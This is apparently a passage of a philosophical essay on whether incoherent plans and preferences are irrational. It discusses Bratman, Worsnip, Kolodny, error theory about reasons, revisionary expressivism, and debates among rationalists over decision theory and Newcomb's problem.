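Some philosophers think this difference comes from belief. Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do something generally thinks she will do it. That is why it sounds like a joke if a man says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. If planning to study involves believing that one will study, then Timna's two plans involve inconsistent beliefs, and we need no separate norm for plans. Bratman replies, as Millgram reports it, that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Timna might have both plans but have lost track of one, and so believe only that she will study. Her beliefs would then be consistent even though her plans clash.

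### Why a planner should care

Bratman first justifies the norms by arguing that planning is useful to creatures with limited time and attention. Timna does not have time to reopen every question whenever a new possibility occurs to her. Planning also lets her prepare on Monday for Thursday and lets other people rely on her. She would get few of these benefits if her plans often conflicted or if she never took the means to carry them out, so anyone who has reason to be a planner has reason to be one who generally follows the norms.

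The difficulty lies in the word "generally". Rule utilitarians, who judge acts by rules and rules by their results, have long faced a similar difficulty. Suppose a policy of not lying has the best results overall, but one lie would do more good than harm. Someone who cares only about results and still refuses to lie seems to be worshipping the rule. In the same way, a habit of not reconsidering may serve Timna well over the years, but if she knows that reconsidering tonight would lead to something better, the value of the habit is no reason to stick to tonight's plan. Bratman accepts this. He still thinks the usefulness of planning is a reason to be a planning agent, but he looks for a different explanation of why the norms have force on each particular occasion.

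His second justification is that coherent plans are part of governing oneself. It starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that there is sometimes a fact about where a person stands on a question, as opposed to which desire happens to be pushing her. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A person governs herself on some matter only if a coherent practical standpoint guides what she does about it.
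2. A planner's standpoint consists partly of her plans.
3. If her plans on the matter conflict, or she intends an end but not the means she believes necessary, she has no clear standpoint on it.
4. So a planner whose plans on a matter are incoherent is not governing herself on that matter.
5. She has a reason to govern herself.
6. So she has a reason to make her plans coherent.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what self-governance consists in. Step 5 is a normative premise, and Bratman is explicit about it. Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, quotes him as saying that a planner's reason to follow the norms "derives in part from our reason to govern our own lives". Step 6 also needs the normative principle that a reason for something is a reason for whatever it requires. An error theorist about reasons would accept neither the premise nor the principle.

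That principle also threatens to bring back bootstrapping. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way and cannot give up the intention. She can then be coherent only by intending to use the cleaver, so a reason to be coherent looks like a reason to intend that. Kieran Setiya has pressed an objection based on intentions that people cannot change. Bratman can reply that he claims only that there is *normally* a reason of self-governance to conform (*Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, 2009). Someone who cannot give up an intention is not governing herself on that matter, and Jo would not change that by intending to use the cleaver.

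People might have a reason to govern themselves because self-governance is among their ends. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that a planner who has this end will find, on reflection, that it supports itself. Millgram objects that appealing to the end seems to beg the question. The argument would be that the planner wants to govern herself, that she needs coherent plans to do so, and that she should therefore have coherent plans. This is an argument from an end to a means, and sceptics like Kolodny and Joseph Raz deny that having an end matters in that way. Bratman could appeal instead to the *value* of self-governance, but Millgram says he would then need to argue that it is valuable.

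Millgram also doubts that people care about self-governance as much as Bratman supposes. For example, readers of romance novels seem to yearn to be swept away, people have children, and they use their phones to change lunch plans by the minute. A battalion commander following someone else's orders isn't governing his own life, but if he intends to take a bridge and fails to bring up the troops he needs, he too has made a mistake. It would be odd if his mistake needed a different explanation from Timna's.

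Millgram suggests reading the argument differently. Unless a person's plans on a matter are coherent, there may be no answer to the question of what she has decided, and so nothing to assess as rational or irrational. This version doesn't need the premise that self-governance is worth having, but it proves less. It shows that someone with incoherent plans has not taken a stand, but not that she has any reason to take one.

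### Ambivalence and changing one's mind

Brunero raises two objections that apply even if we grant that people have a reason to govern themselves. The first is that the argument fails to give some incoherent people a reason to be coherent, because they already have a clear standpoint. In his example, his son intends to go on a bike ride and believes that he will go only if he does his chores, but does not intend to do them. If the son is wholeheartedly in favour of the ride, it is natural to say that he has a clear standpoint on it and is failing to follow through.

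Brunero's second objection is that the argument gives reasons where there should be none. He describes Sally, who is torn between a career in philosophy and a better-paid one in Silicon Valley that would let her give far more to charity. She identifies with both commitments. On Frankfurt's view she lacks a place where she stands, so she would have a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Frankfurt welcomes this result because he regards ambivalence as a disease of the will. Brunero thinks there need be nothing wrong with Sally, since her mixed feelings respond to good reasons on both sides.

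Bratman partly answers the second objection when he discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and he sees the two as incomparable values. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that if the young man decides to stay, he governs himself in staying, because the choice coheres with something he values and does not think is outweighed. Sally could likewise choose philosophy, still feel the pull of the other life, and have a clear standpoint on what to do. This makes it easier to be both ambivalent and self-governing, but it does not resolve the case of the boy with the bicycle.

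Sartre's case also shows what Bratman means by stability. Suppose the young man decides to stay, then reconsiders without learning anything new and decides to fight. He governs himself at each moment, but his decisions do not connect as the parts of a planned activity normally do. On Bratman's view, he therefore governs himself less *over time* than if he had kept to his first decision. Bratman compares a planner's earlier and later activity to two people doing something together. For example, someone might decide in the morning how to answer questions at an evening interview. She intends that her evening self will carry out the plan and fill in the details, and in the evening she intends to follow through on it. Her morning and evening intentions fit together much as those of two people painting a house might.

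Bratman says the comparison is imperfect, since the evening cannot influence the morning. It also supports only a modest conservatism about plans. A law student who finds conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law would be merely stubborn to stay with criminal law, and her larger plan to get the degree still ties her years together if she switches. Successfully controlling one's later conduct is also not enough for self-governance. Ulysses does this when he ties himself to the mast, but he is not governing himself while the sirens sing.

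### Attitudes that do not survive a clear look

Bratman's theory covers only plans, so it does not explain what is wrong with Ravi's beliefs about taxes or with cyclic preferences. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, looks for something that all incoherent combinations have in common. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of what those attitudes are that anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under full transparency. Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. She does not have to recognise that they violate a requirement. The set can also include the absence of an attitude, because means-end incoherence involves lacking an intention.

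In one of Worsnip's examples, you intend to be the one who tells a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you believe that the only way to do it is to call her today. You might still fail, in a familiar way, to form the intention to call, perhaps because the conversation would be awkward and you avoid thinking about the intention and the belief together. But if you said, with both in mind, that you absolutely intend to tell her, that you must call today to do it, and that you have no intention whatsoever of calling, it would sound like a joke. If you meant it, you would not really intend to tell her, though you might wish to. Part of the difference between an intention and a wish is that you can still wish to do something while fully aware that you don't intend to take a step it requires.

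The case of the Boston traveller is easier still. She can intend to spend tonight in Boston and also intend not to, as long as she made one of the plans last month and has forgotten it. Once she considers both together, she will drop one. If she keeps both and does nothing to choose between them, it is hard to see what would make either an intention. This fits well with Bratman's account of what a plan does, since neither plan would settle where she spends the night.

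Worsnip illustrates cyclic preferences with a philosopher deciding what to do on Saturday. The philosopher prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article matters and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to re-watching a television series, because choosing television over the homeless seems callous. But he prefers television to the article, because he is tired and no one is morally obliged to write articles. He can hold all three preferences while he considers the options two at a time. Worsnip says that if the philosopher has all three options vividly in mind, he will feel pressure to resolve the cycle, and that if he feels none, he has only partial desires, not all-things-considered preferences.

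The coffee drinker, with her cycle of preferences among one, two and three lumps of sugar, is a harder test for Worsnip's account. She could write down all three preferences and still not want to revise any of them. Worsnip could reply that these are not preferences all things considered, but each takes into account everything she cares about when she compares those two cups. He could also reply that she is disposed to revise them but something is blocking the disposition. But if a preference is just a settled readiness to choose one thing over another, her preference between one lump and two does not seem to involve any readiness to revise it in light of a third cup. So the account works better for contradictory intentions than for cyclic preferences, and how far it supports a ban on cycles depends on how much we take a preference to involve.

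Worsnip regards weakness of will as the hard case. People often believe that they ought to do something, with the thought clearly in mind, and still do not intend to do it. Gibbard would say that some part of such a person does not really accept the judgement. Worsnip has some sympathy with that answer but thinks it stretches the ordinary idea of a normative judgement too far. He says instead that incoherence comes in degrees. People do have a disposition to bring their intentions into line with their judgements, but it is fairly weak and other things can block it, whereas the disposition in the cheating case is very strong. This lets him call the weak-willed person incoherent without denying that she is right about what she believes.

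### Whether a disposition can be a requirement

A glass is disposed to break when someone drops it. If foam packing keeps it from breaking, it has not violated a requirement to break. So one may wonder why Timna violates a requirement when she keeps both plans because she hasn't thought about them together.

Worsnip's reply first distinguishes whether a requirement is genuine from whether anyone has a reason to comply with it. Victorian etiquette really did require certain things, and a historian can be wrong about what they were, but we need not have any reason to obey it. Etiquette is conventional, though, and the requirements of coherence do not seem to be. Worsnip thinks facts about the attitudes ground these requirements, as convention grounds those of etiquette. He also takes from John Broome a weak sense of "requirement", in which a requirement is simply a condition for having some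 property. If being coherent is a condition of being rational, then rationality requires coherence in that sense.

This adds to the case of the glass a connection with understanding people. If we know that Tim intends to drink a beer and we see him heading for the fridge, we conclude that he believes there is beer in it. We can do this without assuming that he has good reason to drink beer, since he may be missing a child support hearing, or good reason to think there is any left. But we do have to assume that his attitudes fit together. If he believed that the only beer was in the garage, his walk to the fridge would make no sense. On this view, calling someone incoherent means saying that she is harder to make sense of, which is at least part of what people mean by calling someone irrational.

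This explanation is still only partial. One lapse does not make Tim unintelligible if he is coherent most of the time. The disposition Worsnip describes is present on each occasion, unlike the general usefulness of planning, but it is not a reason for Tim to do anything. Worsnip's account predicts that the Boston traveller will change her plans once she considers them together, but it does not explain why she should. He takes no firm stand on whether she also has a reason to change them. He argues that explaining coherence in psychological terms does not automatically prevent it from being normative, and he is right that showing that it does would need a separate argument.

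Worsnip identifies the incoherence of two attitudes with people's disposition to drop one of them, though it also seems natural to say that people drop one *because* the attitudes clash, which would make the disposition a symptom of incoherence. He notes that someone who resists a similar identification in ethics can say that a basic moral principle explains why rightness goes along with certain natural features, but he knows of no comparable principle for coherence. He leaves open whether something deeper explains why attitudes come with these dispositions. Bratman's theory could provide that explanation for intentions. An intention settles what to do, so when two intentions settle the same question differently, one has to give way, because otherwise neither settles it.

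### Kolodny's denial

In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), Kolodny argues that nothing requires intentions to be consistent as such. He explains the appearance of a requirement by the reasons for and against each intention. His view is an error theory only about this supposed requirement. An error theorist about all reasons would reject the reasons his explanation relies on.

To see how such an explanation works, take Gibbard's plans to be in Berkeley and on Mount Kenya on the same day. The usual point of intending to go somewhere is to get there. At least one of these intentions will not get him there, and in the meantime it may cost him an air fare. So there is something to be said against at least one of them, and an observer can know this without knowing which. It is easy to mistake this for a rule against the pair. A similar explanation covers the grocery shopper. If shopping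 is worth the trouble, he has reason to get on his bike, and if it is not, he has no reason to intend to shop. (There is a middle case, in which he has enough reason to shop but would be equally justified in staying at home. Then neither his intention to shop nor his failure to intend the ride is against reason on its own, and the explanation has to fall back on the fact that an intention he will not act on is useless to him.)

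If this is correct, incoherent intentions should be harmless whenever the particular reasons are absent, and the sceptics can point to such cases. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, credits Hugh McCann with an early version of the challenge and Raz and Kolodny with developing it. In his 2016 lectures he mentions three sorts of case. Someone may falsely believe that a means is necessary. A man who thinks he has to cycle to the shop loses nothing by not intending to get on his bike if the shop delivers. Someone may have no good reason for the end, as with Jo, and then it is good that she does not intend to use the cleaver. Sometimes a person seems to do better by having inconsistent intentions.

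Bratman himself gave the best example of this last sort in a 1987 book. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target with each hand. The games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, because both games shut down if she is about to do so. She wins a prize for hitting either target, and she tries for both because that gives her a better chance than concentrating on one. If she intends to hit each target, her intentions are inconsistent, yet she is playing sensibly.

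Bratman replies that she intends to hit neither target. She is *trying* to hit each, and she may intend to hit one or the other, but trying does not require a plan. Bratman has an independent test for intention, which gives him a reply to the suspicion that he is simply discarding a case that does not fit. Worsnip's account invites the same suspicion, since he too says that people who knowingly keep a clashing pair of attitudes do not really have both. On Bratman's test, if the player planned to hit the left target, she would filter out anything incompatible with hitting it, including hitting the right target. Instead, she is trying to hit the right target with her other hand. She also would not promise a friend the prize based on her left-hand attempt alone.

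This reply does not work for every case. A busy woman may have a hundred appointments in her diary, intend to keep each one, and know from experience that she will miss at least one. Each appointment does function as a plan, since she arranges her days around it, and it would be silly to cancel them all, or one at random, for the sake of consistency. Bratman treats the norms as defeasible and allows for cases like this one, as well as trivial and tragic ones. This is sensible, but it concedes something to Kolodny. If a clash between plans is sometimes no fault, then inconsistency alone cannot be what is wrong in the other cases.

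Bratman thinks the planner in those cases goes wrong by failing to govern herself. Kolodny rejects this sort of answer. In a passage that Brunero quotes, he calls it "outlandish" to rank psychic tidiness with final ends like pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Bratman can reply that he does not value tidiness. The video game player's aims are untidy, but she still governs herself because she knows what she is after.

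To decide between them, we would want a case in which someone's plans leave her with no clear standpoint but do her no practical harm. Such cases are hard to construct. Suppose a woman plans to spend Christmas Day with her mother in Leeds and also with her father in Lisbon, and has refundable tickets for both trips. If she means to go wherever the weather allows, she has a single conditional plan, with no conflict. If she really has two plans, she will have acted on both, for example by telling each parent to expect her, and will have to disappoint one of them.

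## Error theory about reasons, and what can survive it

Most people would say that the woman who has promised Christmas to both her parents has a reason to cancel one of the trips soon. Kolodny can agree, because he denies only that incoherence itself gives her a reason. An error theorist about reasons cannot agree, because she thinks nothing counts in favour of anything. She can accept that the mother will be upset and that the daughter would hate to upset her, but she denies that these facts count in favour of cancelling.

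Error theorists disagree about how far to take this, and the disagreement affects what they can say about incoherence.

### How much error theorists deny

J. L. Mackie, who made error theory about morality famous in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), denied that there are "objective prescriptions", demands that apply to people whatever they want and that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. He thought that ordinary moral judgements claim there are such demands. He found them too strange to believe in, because a fact of this sort would have to direct anyone who knew about it, and no other fact we know of does that. He accepted advice that depends on what someone wants. If a man wants to catch the last train, the advice to leave now rests on the ordinary fact that he will miss it otherwise.

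Mackie was writing about ethics, but his argument extends easily to the claim that "it is irrational to have cyclic preferences". The claim is false if it is meant as a demand on everyone, including people who do not mind losing money. It may still be good advice for people who want to keep their money, because it then rests on facts about the trades they would accept.

Jonas Olson rejects every judgement that ascribes an irreducibly normative property, meaning one beyond the facts about psychology and the rest of nature. Williams explains in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism* that this includes judgements about what to believe as well as moral ones. It also includes some claims about reasons to take the means to one's ends, but Olson thinks that others can be true because they are only about what a person desires and what would efficiently satisfy the desire. He would therefore say that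 someone who calls cyclic preferences irrational is wrong if she means that there is an irreducible reason against having them. She may be right if she means that people who have them and want money are liable to lose some, but that is not a normative judgement.

Streumer (2017), in *Unbelievable Errors*, defends the most sweeping version of error theory. He holds that all normative judgements, including instrumental ones, are beliefs that ascribe normative properties, and that no such properties exist. On his view, "you can catch the train only if you leave now" becomes an instrumental judgement only when someone adds that you ought to do what you want, or that you ought to avoid having an end without taking the necessary means. With either addition, the judgement is false. The second addition is very close to the wide-scope requirement of means-end coherence, so Streumer's theory rules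 that requirement out directly. The theory also implies that "it is irrational to have cyclic preferences" is false, whatever the person wants.

Williams points out that Olson and Streumer need not disagree about the truth of any particular judgement. Both can accept that the agent in the money pump ends up with 7 coins and would rather have 10. Both deny that this gives it an irreducible reason to change its preferences. They disagree about whether describing the agent's coins and preference, without claiming that it has such a reason, counts as making an instrumental judgement.

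An error theorist cannot say that all normative judgements are false. If "it is irrational to have cyclic preferences" is false, then "it is not irrational to have cyclic preferences" is true. Williams therefore limits the theory to simple, positive normative judgements that are not tautologies. The negative judgement is true only because nothing is irrational on this theory, so it does not make cyclic preferences permissible. Coherent preferences are not rational either. Some conditional judgements are also true, but they are no more useful. "If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" is true because nothing is better than anything, so it gives no one a reason to rank A above C.

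### Why anyone would accept it

The argument for error theory about reasons works by elimination. Judgements about reasons appear to be beliefs, since people who wonder whether to leave a job usually reason as though they could get the answer wrong. If these judgements are beliefs and any of them is true, then being a reason is either a natural property, of the kind that scientists study, or a further property that does not reduce to natural ones.

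Ben Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, uses an example based on an objection of Derek Parfit's to challenge the view that "should" means "maximises the expected satisfaction of desire". A man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize. The prize is a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure from the trillion years equals one year's worth, which cancels out the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive. One decision theorist says that the man should accept, while another, who is averse to risk, says that he should not. If the view were right, the first would be stating a tautology and the second an obvious falsehood, yet they seem to have a real disagreement.

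There is a different problem with irreducible properties. Two situations that are alike in every ordinary respect cannot differ in what people have reason to do. Gibbard relied on a similar thought when he argued that a complete planner's permissions must follow some natural property. Streumer adds the principle that if two predicates apply to the same things in every possible world, they ascribe the same property. Together, these claims imply that any supposedly irreducible property is a natural one. A realist can resist the principle by pointing out that having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties, even though every triangle with one has the other. The realist must then answer Sharon Street's argument that natural selection shaped our normative intuitions without favouring accurate ones, so it would be a strange coincidence if they matched the normative facts.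 Garfinkel thinks nobody has successfully countered this argument.

An expressivist can reject this argument before it gets to either sort of property. The two decision theorists might differ only in their plans for what to do if offered the lollipop and the torture, in which case their disagreement does not show that either has a false belief. So the argument for error theory depends on showing that ordinary judgements about reasons are attempts to describe something. The way people talk is some evidence that they are, but Gibbard introduced his artificial phrase for decisions to show that people could talk in the same way without describing anything.

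Streumer's argument relies on the idea that one predicate can conceptually entail another. In a review of Streumer's book, Koons suspects this means that anyone who understands both predicates has compelling *reason* to believe that whatever satisfies the first satisfies the second. If so, the argument depends on the kind of reason that Streumer concludes doesn't exist. Streumer could try to define conceptual entailment by what people who understand the predicates are disposed to infer, but people who understand words often miss inferences.

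A more common complaint is that if error theory is true, nobody has a reason to believe it. Error theorists can accept this because their arguments could still be sound. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither condition requires anyone to have a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Calling people irrational without giving them a reason

An error theorist about reasons might keep the word "irrational" by combining Streumer's view of "reason" with Gibbard's 1990 view of "rational". "You have a reason to drop one of those plans" would then express a false belief, while "it is irrational to keep both" would express her acceptance of a norm against keeping both. The case of Jo and the cleaver shows that the two judgments are separable, since people can call Jo irrational without thinking that she has any reason to use the cleaver.

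But many philosophers analyse rationality as responding correctly to reasons. If they are right, this combination does not work. If there are no reasons, nobody can fail to respond to them, so nobody is ever irrational. An expressivist account of "irrational" does not help, because anyone who uses the word in this sense relies on a claim about reasons that the error theorist rejects.

Perhaps rationality consists in responding to the reasons one *believes* one has. A belief about reasons can guide someone, or fail to, even if it is false. The error theorist could then say something true about the daughter with two Christmas trips, who believes that each promise gives her a reason to keep it. But suppose that two people have the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences, and one of them has stopped believing in reasons. On this view, the other is irrational because she still thinks she has a reason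 to rank the cups consistently, while the one who has stopped believing in reasons is not, although her preferences are exactly the same. Someone could then stop being incoherent just by being convinced by Streumer that there are no reasons. That cannot be right if incoherence depends on how someone's preferences fit together.

An error theorist about reasons can consistently accept a requirement of coherence only if coherence depends on the attitudes themselves and not on reasons, as Darwall and Worsnip think. The error theorist can then say that the requirement exists but that no one has a reason to comply with it.

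An error theorist about reasons who is an expressivist about rationality still has to explain why expressivism works for "rational" but not for "reason". Gibbard thinks it works for both. She can't just say that people talk about reasons as if they were facts, because many people talk about rationality that way too. Garfinkel observes that people who recommend Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, seem to regard other methods as incorrect, not just different. A better answer is that a reason is a feature of the situation, such as the price of a ticket, that people take to count in favour of an act, whereas calling someone irrational is mainly a way of criticising them. That difference is real, but it seems a weak basis for two entirely different theories of meaning.

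If it is enough, the combination saves a requirement. A person can accept a norm against cyclic preferences and sincerely criticise people who have them, without making any mistake. If a friend asks why he should care about the norm, she can tell him what happens to people who trade in circles and that she hates the thought of it happening to him. But she cannot defend the norm in the usual way, by saying that either of these is a reason for him to change.

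### Replacing the judgements

In *Revolutionary Expressivism* (2013), Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge argue that if all practical normative judgements turn out to be false, we should become expressivists. Their proposal does not require any of our present judgements to be expressive. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, makes a similar proposal for morality alone. People could keep the old words. "One ought to donate to charity" has the grammar of an assertion, but a speaker could use it only to express approval of donating. Approval is neither true nor false, so the speaker would make no error. In the same way, "cyclic preferences are irrational" could come to express a plan not to have any.

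This proposal is attractive partly because it does not have to fit the way people talk now. A revisionary expressivist can agree with critics who doubt that "ought" works like Gibbard's artificial phrase, and adopt the phrase anyway. He can also ignore that people often say "I ought to, but I'm not going to", because he can connect the new "ought" to planning however he likes. But he cannot stipulate that plans conflict, and they must actually conflict for the new judgements to be consistent or inconsistent with one another.

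Other error theorists would keep our present judgements in some form, but their proposals work badly for judgements about coherence. Olson recommends that people go on holding moral beliefs in everyday life and keep their error theory for places like the seminar room. Someone who did this with coherence would believe both that inconsistent beliefs are irrational and that nothing is irrational. These two beliefs are themselves inconsistent, and she could keep both only by not considering them together. Richard Joyce recommends that we treat morality as a fiction. Olson objects, as Svoboda reports, that a person who only pretends to assert incompatible things is not being inconsistent. For example, an actor is not inconsistent if he plays a believer in one play and an atheist in another.

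Köhler and Ridge say that we should become expressivists, but on the error theory they are assuming, there are no reasons and "we should" claims are false. They reply that their "should" is only about function, like the "should" in "a clock should keep time". Normative talk helps people coordinate and deliberate, and expressive judgements would continue to do this. But why should anyone want these functions to continue? To answer this, Köhler and Ridge first work out which replacement for our current normative judgements would best preserve the functions, and then use the replacement judgements to argue that the functions are worth preserving.

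They admit that this is circular, but deny that it begs the question against their rivals, nearly all of whom also want to preserve the functions. The exception is the abolitionist, who wants to give up normative talk altogether. The argument is a bit like a committee voting by majority to keep majority voting. That settles the matter for members who accept majority votes, but won't convince a member who thinks the committee should stop voting.

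Svoboda avoids the circle by limiting his error theory to morality, so that he can still appeal to practical reasons. In his sketch of these, a person has some reason to do an act if it will get her something she wants. This lets him recommend revisionary expressivism as useful, but it also gives Jo a reason to use the cleaver, since she wants to kill Jay in the most violent way. Svoboda says that he does not depend on this particular account. He still needs practical reasons of some kind, and someone who has given up reasons altogether cannot appeal to them.

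Williams offers a recommendation that uses no reasons at all. He defines a recommendation as an empirical claim about what someone desires and what would effectively promote it. Error theorists generally want what other people want, and would presumably like to keep the benefits of normative talk. Philosophers sometimes call a choice made without reasons arbitrary, but Williams doubts that this will bother an error theorist. It would be odd for her to say that she sees how to get what she wants but will not bother unless there is a normative reason to. (Guy Kahane has suggested that someone who really came to believe that nothing matters might stop caring about most things. Williams points out that the philosophers who have accepted normative error theory do not seem to have lost their desires.)

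This is a good way to recommend a change of vocabulary to people who are mostly coherent. But it depends on their tendency to take the means to their ends, and it works less well if their preferences are incoherent. The agent in the money pump, for example, always prefers another option to the one it has. It can learn from a recommendation in Williams's sense that it will lose coins if it trades in a circle, but not which preference to drop.

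Williams prefers a different replacement, on which normative words *report* the speaker's desires and her beliefs about how to promote them. He argues that expressivists have trouble with disagreement and with logic. Neither objection seems decisive. Expressivists can use ordinary factual language to disagree about which means are effective, and Gibbard's pairs of worlds and hyperplans are designed to handle the logic. Reporting has a drawback for claims about coherence. On Williams's scheme, "cyclic preferences are irrational" might report the speaker's belief that such preferences are an ineffective means to people's ends. That belief could be false if money pumps are rare enough. An expressivist's plan to avoid cycles would not be false in that case, though she may see less point in it.

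Revisionary expressivism saves a practice in which people go on criticising incoherent plans and revising their own, in familiar words. Williams cites some evidence that such words affect behaviour. In one study, students ate less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, and in another, credit card customers defaulted less often after receiving a moral appeal. But presumably most of these people thought the words described something, and Williams concedes that evidence about the effect on error theorists may be hard to find.

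### Keeping only the description

A less demanding option is to stop making the judgement and only describe what happens. If Timna plans both to study and to see a film, she cannot tell a friend where to find her. If she notices the clash, she will probably drop one of the plans, as Worsnip's account of attitudes predicts. An error theorist can accept both claims, since neither implies that Timna ought to do anything.

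Streumer himself makes a claim of this kind when he argues that nobody can believe his error theory, where believing something means being wholly confident of it. He argues that anyone who believed the theory would see that it implies there is no reason to believe it, and that people cannot believe something while believing there is no reason to. Streumer thinks this helps the theory, because it undermines objections to it. Olson and others think we can believe it. Whoever is right, Streumer is claiming only that people can't combine the two beliefs. On his own theory, it would be false to say that combining them is irrational.

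An error theorist must also describe plans without using normative ideas. Williams assumes that we can say what a desire is without them, and adds that if we can't, he will use some similar attitude instead. The corresponding assumption about plans is less obvious. A New Year's resolution that has no effect on anyone's behaviour seems to have failed to do what plans are *supposed* to do. If what makes a state a plan is partly what it is supposed to do, an error theorist can't use the idea of a plan. She has to say instead that plans are states that usually settle what people do, and that the resolution was an exception.

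This third option saves a **regularity**, which is that people whose plans clash generally drop one of them. It is useful to Timna's friend, who can predict that she won't turn up in both places, and to a psychologist who wants to know why people abandon plans. It is less useful to Timna. If she has noticed the clash and is wondering what to do, knowing the regularity does not help her, because she can't decide by waiting to see which plan she drops.

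### Correct decision theories without normative facts

People who write about AI and rationality have had much the same argument, often about decision theory instead of ethics. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) includes some alternatives on which there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about rationality. One of these allows for facts about the right way to turn circular preferences into orderly ones. On the last alternative, there are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational. Dai illustrates this with the possibility that no decision theory does better than all the others in every situation, and that there is no agreed way to say which is best overall.

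Garfinkel points out that nearly all the usual objections to moral facts apply to normative facts in general, which makes it harder to give up facts about value while keeping facts about rationality. For example, anyone who finds it mysterious how we could detect that cruelty is wrong should find it just as mysterious how we could detect that a way of choosing is the correct one.

Garfinkel's main target is the online rationalist community, many of whose members deny that there are normative facts but still join research into which decision theory is correct. A standard problem in this research is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box with a small sum in it. Causal decision theorists say that you should take both boxes, because your choice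 cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theorists say that you should take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the large sum. Some writers in the community argue that both theories are wrong and that a newer one, functional decision theory, is correct. But if there are no facts about what anyone should do, none of these theories is correct. Garfinkel compares people who deny normative facts and still join this debate to an atheist who eagerly follows arguments about which god is the true one.

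Several people answered him in the comments. One suggested that normative language is a convenient shorthand. A physicist can say that two events happened at the same time without denying relativity, and she can specify the frame of reference if asked. Similarly, "you should use Bayes' rule" might be short for the claim that Bayes' rule gives the most accurate beliefs, plus an expression of approval and an assumption about what the listener wants. Another commenter distinguished the empirical claim that Bayesian methods are best for understanding the world from the claim that everyone should use them whatever their goals. Only the second claim requires normative facts, and he doubted that many rationalists believed it.

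Garfinkel replied that the shorthand leaves something out. Suppose someone says that Bayesian updating converges on the truth given unlimited evidence and computing power, and concludes that if you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian. A critic could accept the convergence result but reject the conclusion, arguing that because our lives are finite, we should use a more cautious rule that makes serious mistakes less likely. If the critic has understood the conclusion, it must go beyond the mathematics. The commenter answered that the missing part is also empirical. It is an assumption that rough approximations to the ideal method work well in practice.

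That answer covers many but not all cases. Two people could agree about how often each rule leads to serious mistakes and still disagree about which to use, because one of them minds such mistakes more. There seems to be no further fact for them to disagree about. An expressivist would say that they disagree about what to do. Garfinkel considers this sort of view and does not find it plausible as an account of what people are *trying* to say when they call a decision theory correct. A revisionary expressivist could agree with him and suggest that people start to mean something different by it.

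Garfinkel also distinguishes searching for the correct decision theory from studying how algorithms perform. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about how much money each kind of agent will tend to win in Newcomb's problem, so they must disagree about something else. He put the chance that research into the correct theory would help to avoid large accidental harms from AI at under 10 per cent. He was more hopeful about comparing algorithms, because that requires no normative facts once someone has chosen a measure of performance. But the choice of measure can decide the result. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two agents does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the best algorithm depends on whether we imagine changing one agent's algorithm or both.

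### Carlsmith on deciding what to do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who deny normative facts should bother to make their views coherent. A realist who finds that three of her moral convictions are inconsistent concludes that at least one is false, but someone who thinks there are no normative facts could apparently ignore the inconsistency. Carlsmith himself thinks ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do. This view is close to Gibbard's and has the same difficulty explaining why inconsistency matters.

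One possible answer is that some people simply like to be consistent. Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying, partly because it makes consistency one preference to weigh against others. If you have decided to buy a suit and have also decided not to buy it, you do not need to work out how much you value consistency. A policy of doing both "just isn't a thing", as he puts it, so no preference will let you carry it out.

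This is a good point, but it applies to what people can *do*. People can have both intentions, as the Boston traveller did when she forgot one of her plans, but they cannot carry both out. An error theorist can accept this limit because it is a fact of logic and requires no reasons.

Cyclic preferences are different, as Carlsmith recognises. Many people would choose to improve everyone's life while adding extra people whose lives are worth living. They would also make a population more equal if that raised its average and total happiness. Repeating such steps can lead from a small, very happy population to an enormous one whose members are barely happy, and many people would much rather have the small one. Someone with all these preferences can act on each of them when she has only two options, so she has a policy she can carry out. She also has to do something when all three options are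 available, but her preferences between pairs do not determine what.

A contradiction does appear if she accepts a further principle about risk. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. The first lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and the second an even chance of oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first lottery looks better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second looks better too. The principle requires her to choose any lottery that looks better in this way, so she must choose each over the other, which is impossible. She could avoid the contradiction by dropping the principle, and Carlsmith imagines someone who has never seen the appeal of such principles doing so.

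Money pumps are meant to persuade people who may not care about principles but do care about money. Carlsmith finds them less convincing than he once did. Pure cases, in which someone pays to end up exactly where she started, seem rare in ordinary life, and a person who sees one coming can pick an option and stick to it. Someone who wants more money or influence might also gain more from practising public speaking than from making her preferences coherent.

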